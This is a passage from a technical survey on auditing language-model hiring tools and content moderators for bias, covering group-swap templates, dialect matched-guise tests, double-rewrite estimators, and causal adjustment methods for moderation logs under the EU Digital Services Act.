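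The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 of Facchini's runs, so the direction of an effect can stay the same when the model changes. The size of the effect is an estimate for one model version on one date. New York City still accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every reply and repeating the audit whenever the model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule.

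A model change in the middle of an audit is harder to notice. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and an audit that continued through the switch would have averaged results from two models. If the recorded version changes, the auditor should stop adding to the old estimate and start a new one, using the same pairs of applications so that the two results are comparable.

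## Rewriting texts to change one feature, with content moderation as the test case

An auditor can change the name on a résumé and leave every other word alone. This is often impossible in content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. A platform may want to know whether its moderator removes more posts in African American English (a dialect with its own consistent grammar) or mistakes sarcasm for abuse. Dialect, sarcasm and tone run through a whole post, so the auditor has to rewrite the post to change them. Rewriting thousands of posts by hand is slow, but a second model can do it quickly. That model may also fix the spelling, soften an insult or drop a detail, and those changes may affect the moderator's decision instead of the feature being tested.

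### What a word swap can test

A word swap does work for one question in moderation, which is whether the decision depends on the group a post attacks. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detectors. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group they mention (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants). All seven have the same correct label, "hateful" for 325 templates and "not hateful" for 96.

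For each group $g$, Wang and Song calculated the excess error

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big),$$

where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misclassifies template $t$ when it mentions group $g$. They calculated it separately for hateful and harmless templates. All four models they tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless posts) above 0.95. But one of them, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points.

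The models also gave an explanation for each answer. Hy4's explanations classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates on which Hy4 missed the version about women. The explanations may not reveal what caused the decision, and Wang and Song treat them only as the models' stated criteria.

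The swap may change more than the group mentioned. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the trait and suggests a motive. This might explain some of the errors, such as those on "that woman" and "women like you", but not why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

Comparing different posts about different groups can be misleading. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, its excess error for Black people was only 3.6 points. Of its 13 errors on the statements about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes these slurs for only some groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) may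 have a similar problem, because it audits filters and moderation tools by comparing how often they flag sentences about different groups, and those sentences may also differ in what they say.

Templates are short and artificial, so *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a language model to replace the group mentioned in existing posts. This produced 15,175 new posts when the model chose the replacement and 21,562 when it worked from a fixed list, which gives the auditor more control over the swap. Neither method helps with reclaimed slurs, because a slur that one community has reclaimed may have no equivalent for another.

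### Matched guises and dialect

Early evidence on dialect came from comparing different posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. But people who write in different dialects may also write about different things, so dialect does not necessarily explain the difference in labels.

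Sociolinguists had developed an experiment for this problem by 1960. In a matched-guise test, the same person makes recordings in two languages or dialects, and listeners judge the speaker's traits from each recording. A difference in the judgments therefore can't come from a difference between speakers.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They inserted each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to various adjectives. One design paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, which comes closer to isolating the effect of dialect. Another used 2,000 unpaired tweets, which comes closer to the natural effect of dialect because topic varies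 with it as it does in real life.

Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives results for hypothetical trials in which the defendant's text was the only evidence. With both designs pooled, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English texts.

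When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group were all positive, but the top five for speakers of African American English were all negative. An audit that swaps only names could miss these negative associations with the dialect. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general dislike of dialects or nonstandard spelling could not adequately explain the results.

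These models are old, and the prompts asked about the speaker, while a moderator has to judge the post. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used a task closer to moderation, asking 19 models to label messages for toxicity and anger. The messages in each of its 20 pairs had the same content, and the researchers created the dialect versions by applying features from a documented list, such as "ain't" and dropped forms of "to be". Each model repeated each task 50 times, but the main test counted each pair as one observation. This method gives researchers close control over how the messages differ, but makes the dialect less realistic. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic dialect understates the effects of real dialect, which is a reason to start from real posts and translate them.

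### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the unwanted changes that a rewriting model makes. It measures how much features such as length or positive sentiment raise the scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it to write better ones. The method can also be used on a moderator that scores posts, because it needs only a text and its score.

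Let $R(y)$ be the score of text $y$, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the feature if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. Reber and colleagues compare three estimators. The naive estimator is the difference in mean scores between texts with and without the feature, and it is confounded in the way Fong and Grimmer describe.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite. For a text that has the feature, the estimated effect is

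$$R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0)).$$

The double-rewrite estimator, which they call RATE, has the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the feature. It then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score:

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)).$$

For a text that starts without the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. Averaging over all the texts gives the average treatment effect (ATE), and averaging over only those that started with the feature gives the effect on the treated.

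Suppose a moderator scores how acceptable a post is, giving 2 points for a polite tone and 1 point for having no typos. The rewriter always fixes typos, whatever else the auditor asks it to do. The true effect of politeness is 2 points.

| Original post | Original score | Score after one rewrite | Score after two rewrites | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
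| Polite, with typos | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rude, with typos | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

For the polite post, the first rewrite loses 2 points for tone but gains 1 for spelling, so politeness appears to be worth 1 point. For the rude post, both changes raise the score, so politeness appears to be worth 3. The double rewrite gives 2 both times because it compares two texts with clean spelling. The single-rewrite errors would cancel if half the posts were polite, but if 80% were, the average would be $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$.

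The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side changes, $\xi$, come from the same distribution whether it is adding the feature or removing it. It doesn't have to make the same change every time. The second is that the side changes add to the score separately from everything else:

$$R = a(W, Z) + r(\xi),$$

where $W$ is the feature and $Z$ is whatever the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

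$$a(1,Z) + E[r(\xi)] - a(0,Z) - E[r(\xi)] = a(1,Z) - a(0,Z),$$

which is the effect of the feature on that text. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimator is unbiased and converges on the true effect as the number of texts grows. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and do not claim that real rewriters always meet them.

The researchers tested the method on an effect that should be zero. They added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then estimated how much starting with a vowel changed a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while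 comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the full set of reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In another test, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. This effect should also be about zero. They varied the mix of reviews until every long review was positive and every short one negative. At that point the naive comparison has no overlap, because no long and short reviews share the same sentiment. Rewriting supplies the missing texts, such as a short positive review. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout. The single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero but drifted downward as the correlation between length and sentiment grew.

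The correction can matter for ordinary texts too. One reply about the history of video game controls, written casually with lower-case sentences, scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite brought the score to 0.147. The apparent benefit of length is 0.038 when the longer version is compared with the original, but 0.007 when it is compared with the shortened version, presumably because the first rewrite also polished the prose. Across several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found that the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long replies may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so an auditor can afford the second rewrite.

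### Where the errors do not cancel

If the rewriter makes different side changes in each direction, the double rewrite is biased. Let $e_1$ be the average amount that side changes add to the score when the rewriter adds the feature, and $e_0$ the average amount when it removes the feature. The double-rewrite estimate is then

$$\tau + (e_1 - e_0),$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect. A second rewrite removes only the part of the error that is the same in both directions.

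One of Reber and colleagues' own examples shows how this can happen. The original text lists what a criminal justice degree prepares a student to do. When asked to make the text negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree was "unable to" do these things, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. GPT-4o then restored the claim when asked to make that version positive, and the score rose to 0.109. The double rewrite treats the whole difference of 0.070 as the effect of sentiment, although the factual claim also changed.

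Dialect is especially likely to cause this problem. A model translating a post out of African American English may remove slang and profanity along with the grammar, and a model translating into the dialect may add them. Suppose the dialect itself raises the chance of removal by 5 percentage points. If the slang added in one direction raises it by 4 more and the profanity removed in the other direction lowers it by 3, the double rewrite gives an estimate of $5 + 4 - (-3) = 12$ points.

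*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used two translations on a large scale. Its researchers took 17,479 tweets in the dialect, translated them into standard English with Gemini 3 Flash, and translated the results back. Six open models then labelled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. The main measure keeps only tweets for which the model gave the original and the back-translation the same label, and asks how often the standard version also got that label:

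$$\text{cDGI} = \Pr(y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{SAE}} \mid y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{back}}).$$

The calculation also excludes tweets if native speakers did not find their back-translation natural. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of the remaining tweets got a different label in standard English.

This filter does not remove random variation. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would score one third, even though it ignored dialect. Dividing the published share of tweets with three matching labels by the published cDGI gives an estimate of how often each model gave both dialect versions the same label. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of tweets.

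| Model | Same label for original and standard English | Same label for all three versions | cDGI | Same label for original and back-translation (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 84% | 0.87 | 97% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81% | 79% | 0.83 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49% | 30% | 0.58 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 28% | 0.53 | 53% |

Gemma-3 looks the least biased by the published measure, but its labels give the clearest evidence of a response to dialect. It almost always gave the two dialect versions the same label, and it was much more likely to give the standard version a different one. Llama-3.1-70B's labels differed nearly as often between the two dialect versions as between the dialect and standard versions, so most of its inconsistency may have nothing to do with dialect. Auditors of a moderator should make the same comparison and also report the direction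 of the changes, because an agreement rate does not show which version the moderator removes more often.

The original and the back-translation can match even when the standard version between them is inaccurate, for example if the translator weakens a threat on the way out and strengthens it on the way back. Using a model to check the tone is also risky, because models may misread the tone of a dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that in texts with many features of African American English, GPT-4o-mini and a related model missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often as in other texts, and the best-performing models more often detected anger and disgust that weren't there. People who know the dialect should compare the original directly with the standard version.

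The second assumption, that side changes add to the score, usually fails for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the moderator in the earlier example removes every post that scores below 2.5. The polite post with typos scores 2, and a rude version with the same typos would score 0, so the moderator would remove both. After two rewrites, the polite version scores 3 and stays up, while the rude version scores 1 and is removed. The double rewrite correctly measures the effect of tone for posts with clean spelling, but not for the post the user wrote. An auditor with access to the score should apply the correction to the score, then test the yes-or-no decision on lightly edited originals.

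The moderator may also react to the rewriter's style. If the moderator gives every model-written post an extra point, the extra point cancels out when two rewritten versions are compared. If it is more lenient toward dialect when a post looks polished, the audit will understate the penalty for real users. Comparing the decisions on the original and the twice-rewritten post gives some idea of how much the rewriter's style affects the moderator. The auditor can also repeat part of the audit with a different rewriter, or with versions written by people, to see whether the estimate changes.

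Some features cannot be switched in every text. When Reber and colleagues asked for changes in sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes "perfectly square" became one about folding them "frustratingly square". They kept only datasets in which the feature was well defined. In moderation, an auditor could drop posts that the rewriter can't handle, but the result would then apply only to the remaining posts.

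### Side effects of editing a model

An auditor with open weights could instead edit a model so that it writes with or without a feature. To compare two versions of the same sentence, the auditor has to separate the effect of the edit from the randomness in the model's writing. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, do this by holding the random draw fixed. They describe the choice of each token as

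$$w_t = \arg\max_w \big[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_t(w)$ is the model's score for token $w$ given the text so far, and $u_t(w)$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Choosing the highest total gives each token exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Given a sentence the original model wrote, the method samples noise that could have produced it, then runs the edited model with the same noise.

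Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of editing a model. In one test, they edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome and had it continue 500 unrelated sentence openings from Wikipedia. A perfectly targeted edit would have left these continuations unchanged, but they differed from the originals by 10% to 15% in edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one text into the other. Other kinds of edits caused larger differences.

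The edit also changed details other than the city in sentences about the Louvre. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small change early in a sentence can alter the rest. Of 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 45.4% still did so after the edit.

These figures describe edits to a model, so they do not measure how accurately a model follows an instruction to rewrite a post. But they show that controlling the random draw is not enough to isolate one feature. Even if the same noise produced both versions, the one that mentions Rome may also mention a pope, and a moderator could react to either.

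### When two versions should be treated alike

A moderator can be correct to decide differently about two versions of a text if only one of them breaks the platform's rule.

| | Moderator makes the same decision | Moderator makes different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions break the rule, or neither does | Both right or both wrong | Exactly one wrong |
| Only one version breaks the rule | Exactly one wrong | Both right or both wrong |

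The original and rewritten posts should be treated identically only if the rewrite leaves any rule violation unchanged. Even then, a moderator can treat both versions the same and be wrong about both. In Wang and Song's audit, MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across the target groups, so comparing groups would not have revealed them.

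Faithfully translating a post between dialects should normally not change whether it breaks a rule, but changing its tone might. Turning an insult into a polite disagreement matters under a rule against harassment, but not under a rule against revealing private addresses. Removing sarcasm can reverse a post's meaning. If someone mocks a bigot by pretending to agree, a sincere version endorses the bigotry, so the moderator should treat the two differently.

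The wording of the rule also matters. Wang and Song repeated their test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. It lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition did not significantly reduce either model's gap for women. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of its explanations mentioned that the definition did not list immigrants. These decisions were errors by HateCheck's labels, but Hy4 was arguably applying the definition as written. A platform that wants to protect immigrants should list them in its rule.

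The right decision about a reclaimed slur can depend on who wrote it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight model moderators on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, assuming its author belonged to the group. The models agreed poorly with the majority label, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the models. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

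This audit measures wrong decisions but does not estimate the effect of any one feature, because the posts are all different. An auditor could extend it by showing a moderator the same post twice, describing the author once as a member of the group and once as an outsider. If community members consider the post acceptable only from a member, a moderator that ignores the description will get one version wrong.

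Changing the rule can also shift decisions without making the moderator better at telling reclaimed language from derogatory language. Chance and Chang amended the policy of another model, ShieldGemma, to say that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts, but the risk of missing abuse increased.

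Political slant raises the same problem, and the evidence on it is thinner. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) investigates whether giving a model a political persona changes its moderation, so it varies the moderator instead of the post. To test a moderator for slant, an auditor could take an insult aimed at one party's supporters and redirect it at the other's. This works if the rule covers both parties equally. The test is harder with claims about policy, because the opposite of a false claim may be true, and a rule against misinformation should then treat the two claims differently.

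Someone also has to decide which versions break the rule, and those labels can be biased. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarizes a 2019 study in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A moderator that penalizes the dialect could look accurate when compared with such biased labels. The auditor should use annotators who know the dialect, and have different people label the two versions so that nobody gives both the same label just to be consistent.

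The audit should then report results separately for harmless posts and for posts that break the rule. Suppose a moderator removes 12% of posts in African American English and 8% of the same posts rewritten in standard English. If all the posts are harmless, the wrongful removal rate is 4 percentage points higher for the dialect. If all of them break the rule, the same gap means the moderator misses more abuse in standard English.

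## Estimating effects from logs when the model cannot be queried

Rewriting a post helps only if the auditor can send the new version to the moderation model. A regulator or outside researcher may have only a platform's log of past posts and decisions. Suppose they want to know whether the platform's model removes posts because they contain swear words. Posts with swear words are more likely to contain attacks on people, so the auditor has to adjust for that difference and any others that affect the decision.

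### What auditors can get under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain every removal or other restriction to the affected user, and to send the explanation to a public database. The European Commission counts about 3.8 billion of these "statements of reasons" over six months. According to the Commission's *API and Schema*, each statement gives the type of restriction, the rule or law behind it, the facts the platform relied on, and whether the decision was automated.

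This database can't support the profanity audit. It does not contain the posts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and it covers only restrictions, so it has no comparison group of posts that the platform left up. It is more useful for studying moderation in bulk. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, used 439 million statements from eight very large platforms to study automation and the countries in which restrictions apply.

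Article 40 of the Act also gives researchers access to data, but only from services with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Independent researchers can get data that is already public, which excludes removed posts. To get non-public data, a researcher must belong to a research institution and apply to a national regulator with a project on "systemic risks", which include discrimination and threats to free expression. Applications opened on 29 October 2025 (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). The regulator normally has 80 working days to send the platform a request or explain why it won't. Researchers may then have to work in a secure environment without receiving a copy of the data.

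The Commission describes Article 40 as a possible way to get the posts behind the statements of reasons, but platforms may resist. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the Act never defines "data" and that platforms interpret it narrowly to mean aggregated and anonymized datasets. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access even to public data. An applicant planning a moderation audit should ask for the full text of a random sample of the posts the model reviewed, including those it left up.

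### How a detailed summary of the text destroys overlap

Posts with the same words can't differ in profanity, so the auditor has to reduce each post $X$ to a representation $b(X)$, such as an embedding, and compare profane and clean posts with similar representations. The representation must capture the features that affect removal and are more common in one group, but it must also leave some uncertainty about whether the post is profane. The propensity score, $e(X) = \Pr(T = 1 \mid b(X))$, is the probability that a post with that representation is profane ($T = 1$). If it is close to 0 or 1, nearly all posts with that representation are in the same group, so there are few posts in the other group to compare them with.

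These requirements conflict, because an embedding detailed enough to show that a post is an attack will usually also show that it contains a swear word. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, measure the problem with $R$, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing the treatment from the representation. They prove that for any $\alpha$ between 0 and one half,

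$$\Pr\big(\alpha \le e(X) \le 1-\alpha\big) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

The best guess about a post's treatment is wrong with probability $e(X)$ or $1 - e(X)$, whichever is smaller. That probability is at least $\alpha$ for every post with a propensity between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. These posts therefore add at least $\alpha$ times their share to the overall error rate $R$, so their share can't exceed $R/\alpha$. With an error rate of 1% and $\alpha = 0.1$, at most 10% of posts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. In a log of 50,000 posts, at most 5,000 have reasonable comparisons.

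The auditor can't observe $R$ directly, but it can't exceed the true error rate of any classifier that detects the treatment from the representation. The auditor can therefore train one and test it on held-out posts. A very low error rate is a warning, but a rate of 10% or more is uninformative at $\alpha = 0.1$ because the bound is then at least 100%.

A low error rate can come from the log itself or from the representation. If nearly every profane post in the log is an attack and nearly every clean post is harmless, the confounder separates the groups and a different representation won't help. Neubrander and colleagues describe a different problem, in which the log contains both profane and clean attacks, and both profane and clean harmless posts, but the representation makes the profane and clean posts look incomparable.

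### Training a language model to make the adjustment

Later work usually starts from the methods of Pryzant and colleagues (2021) and Gui and Veitch (2023). Both train a small language model to summarize each text in a way that predicts the outcome. For every post, the trained model predicts the chance of removal if the post is profane, $Q_1(X)$, and if it is clean, $Q_0(X)$. Pryzant and colleagues estimate the effect as the average of $Q_1(X) - Q_0(X)$.

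Gui and Veitch add a propensity score, but estimate it from the two numbers $Q_1(X)$ and $Q_0(X)$ instead of the whole representation. The idea is to discard information that predicts profanity but not removal. They then combine the parts in a doubly robust estimator:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Q_1(X_i) - Q_0(X_i) + \frac{T_i\,(Y_i - Q_1(X_i))}{e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)(Y_i - Q_0(X_i))}{1-e(X_i)}\right].$$

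The last two terms correct the predictions using their errors on the observed decisions. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the outcome predictions or the propensity scores are right. But if a profane post has a propensity of 0.01, its prediction error is multiplied by 100, so a few such posts can determine the result. Researchers often cap extreme scores or drop the posts that have them.

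Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, tested both methods on texts whose true effect they could estimate reliably. They had people write political arguments with or without intellectual humility, such as admitting uncertainty. Other people edited each argument to add or remove the humility without changing anything else, and a third group rated the results. The researchers then created confounding by selecting texts according to how respectful they were and adjusting the ratings to match.

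Neither language-model method recovered the effect. A much simpler method consistently recovered it by estimating propensity scores from word counts and weighting the texts accordingly. But predicting the outcome from the same word counts failed, so using a simple representation doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either.

Tierney and colleagues attribute the failures largely to lost overlap, but their figures suggest that the representation in Gui and Veitch's method also missed the confounder. The method's estimates resembled the unadjusted difference in means, as they would in that case. Its overlap was also not much worse than with word counts. Depending on the outcome, 67% to 85% of the texts had propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 83% with word counts. An auditor who checks only overlap would not notice a missed confounder.

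### Hiding the words that define the feature

Neubrander and colleagues propose that the auditor list the words that define the treatment, delete them from every text, and adjust for a representation of the text that remains. If this remaining text gives no further information about the treatment once the true confounders are known, the propensity scores are guaranteed to stay at least as far from 0 and 1 as those based on the true confounders.

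The first test of deletion used topic models, which summarize a text by how much of it comes from each of several topics. The true effect was 0.5, and the unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.110 on average. When the model included the treatment words, 99.98% of documents had propensities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting those words cut this share to 1.7% and reduced the bias of the weighted estimate from 0.090 to 0.009.

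Language models rely on word order, so deleting words can damage their summaries. Neubrander and colleagues instead replace the words with a blank marker, which weakens the guarantee. In the profanity audit, a marker would appear in every profane post and no clean one, revealing the treatment. Neubrander and colleagues reduce this problem by training on the masked texts but computing the final representations from the original ones, and by penalizing extreme propensity scores during training.

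The test used Amazon reviews and simulated outcomes, with positive or negative wording as the treatment. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| Outcome and confounding | Unadjusted | Pryzant and colleagues | Gui and Veitch, scores capped | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, weaker | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no, stronger | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Continuous, weaker | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
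| Continuous, stronger | 1.06 | 0.78 | 0.16 | −0.07 |

With masking, 87% to 98% of the test reviews had propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 2% to 6% for Gui and Veitch's method. However, masking still left over 40% of the bias in the second row. The test also favored masking, because the researchers took the confounders from the masked text, so hiding the treatment words could not hide a confounder. In moderation, masking often would hide one. For example, a slur is both a profane word and the evidence that a post attacks a group, so masking it can make an attack look harmless.

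Neubrander and colleagues also applied the method to real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. This is close to an auditor's situation because nobody can send the companies an edited complaint. They estimated how hedged rather than confident wording affects the chance of a timely response. The unadjusted difference was −3.3 percentage points. Masking reduced it to −0.6, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 2.3. The method of Pryzant and colleagues gave −2.2 and was the only one whose interval excluded zero. The choice of method can therefore change the conclusion, but these results don't show which method is right because the true effect is unknown.

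Masking works best for features that a word list can define, so it is poorly suited to sarcasm or dialect.

### Removing the feature from the embedding

An auditor without a word list could try to remove the treatment from the finished embedding, as Feldman and colleagues do for texts they generate by steering a model. They use a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. They pick a feature related to the concept they want to study, such as civility, and strengthen it by varying amounts. They then measure how strongly the feature appears in each text and compare the top fifth of texts with the bottom fifth.

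Ordinary embeddings of these texts predicted almost perfectly which group each text belonged to. Feldman and colleagues therefore residualize the embeddings. They predict each dimension from the treatment, subtract the prediction, and adjust for what remains. A shortcut is to drop the first principal component (the direction along which the embeddings vary most), which contained much of the information about the treatment.

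They also bound the error that remains:

$$|\tilde\tau - \tau| \le 2L\delta,$$

where $\tilde\tau$ is the estimate with unlimited data. Here $\delta$ is the largest remaining difference between the groups' other features after the adjustment, and $L$ is how much the outcome can change per unit of that difference. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and a one-unit difference can change the chance of removal by at most 40 percentage points, the error is at most 8 points. The auditor can't measure either quantity from a log.

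Residualizing can also remove the confounding that the auditor needs to adjust for. Suppose 75% of profane posts and 25% of clean posts are attacks, and one dimension of the embedding records whether a post is an attack. When the treatment is either present or absent, the best prediction of that dimension is its group average, so residualizing subtracts that average. Both groups then average zero, and the dimension no longer reflects that profane posts are more often attacks. A linear regression that adjusts for the residualized dimension gives exactly the unadjusted difference in removal rates. More flexible methods can use other differences between the groups, but not the difference in averages. Neubrander and colleagues found this problem with LEACE, a related method that erases all linear information about the treatment. Its bias in the topic-model test was 0.110, the same as with no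 adjustment.

The problem is smaller in Feldman and colleagues' design. Each starting text contributes versions to both groups, and they weight the versions to keep the groups balanced, so they need to adjust only for the side effects of steering. In their simulations, residualizing greatly reduced bias compared with using the full embeddings. But they generated the outcomes from the residualized embeddings, so the method was certain to keep the simulated confounders. A log has no matched starting texts, and its direction of greatest variation is more likely to be topic than profanity, so dropping that direction could discard an important confounder.

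### Measuring how fragile an estimate is

None of these methods can show that the representation kept everything important. Lin and colleagues instead calculate how much the missing information would have to matter to overturn the result. If $\hat\tau$ is the estimate and $\tau$ the isolated effect, then, leaving sampling error aside,

$$|\hat\tau - \tau| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

Fidelity, $\sigma^2$, is the mean squared error of the outcome predictions. Overlap, $\nu^2$, is the mean squared weight, which for the average effect equals the mean of $1/e(X) + 1/(1-e(X))$. Smaller values are better for both. The auditor has to choose $C_Y$ and $C_D$, which describe how much the missing information would improve the outcome predictions and change the weights, respectively. The true effect could have the opposite sign only if $C_Y C_D$ exceeds the robustness value, $|\hat\tau|/(\sigma\nu)$.

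For example, suppose two representations both give an estimated effect of 6 percentage points.

| | A few coded features | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity scores | 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.02 or 0.98 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| $\nu$ | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Robustness value | 0.060 | 0.024 |

The embedding predicts removals better, but its estimate is more fragile because overlap is poor. To judge whether 0.060 is reassuring, the auditor can leave out a feature known to matter, such as whether the post names a person, and see how large $C_Y$ and $C_D$ become. If values that large wouldn't reverse the estimate's sign, missing information would have to matter more than that feature to reverse it.

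Lin and colleagues tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, using a clinical trial as the benchmark. They compared representations ranging from word categories to large embeddings. Every 95% interval contained both the trial's effect and zero, so the test could not show which representation was best. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 dimensions improved overlap and moved their estimates inside the trial's confidence interval. One of the two most robust estimates came from seven attributes that GPT-3.5 had extracted from each post. A moderation auditor could similarly have a model record whether each post threatens someone, names a group or quotes another user, which would give people labels they can check, unlike an embedding.

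### Using the internal representation of a generating model

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) presents GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI), a method that avoids training a new representation of the text. An open model writes the texts from randomly assigned prompts, or repeats existing texts word for word, and the researcher saves the model's internal activations, $R_i$, for each text. When the model generates text without random sampling, these activations fully determine the text, so in principle they contain every feature a reader could respond to. In practice, Imai and Nakamura use only the activations at the last token, which are 4,096 numbers for Llama 3 8B.

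Adjusting for all of $R_i$ would destroy overlap, because $R_i$ also determines the treatment. GPI therefore trains a neural network to compress $R_i$ into a "deconfounder", $f(R_i)$, that helps predict the outcome in texts with and without the treatment. It estimates propensity scores from $f(R_i)$ only after this training, because training $f(R_i)$ to predict the treatment as well would push it to encode the treatment. Finally, GPI applies the doubly robust formula above, using separate parts of the data for training and estimation.

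The key assumption is separability, which means that the treatment can be changed without changing the other features that affect the outcome, and that those features do not determine the treatment. For example, a writer can add or remove a mention of military service in a politician's biography without changing the education section. Separability is much harder to defend when the treatment is a feature such as "hostile tone" and the confounder is "insulting content".

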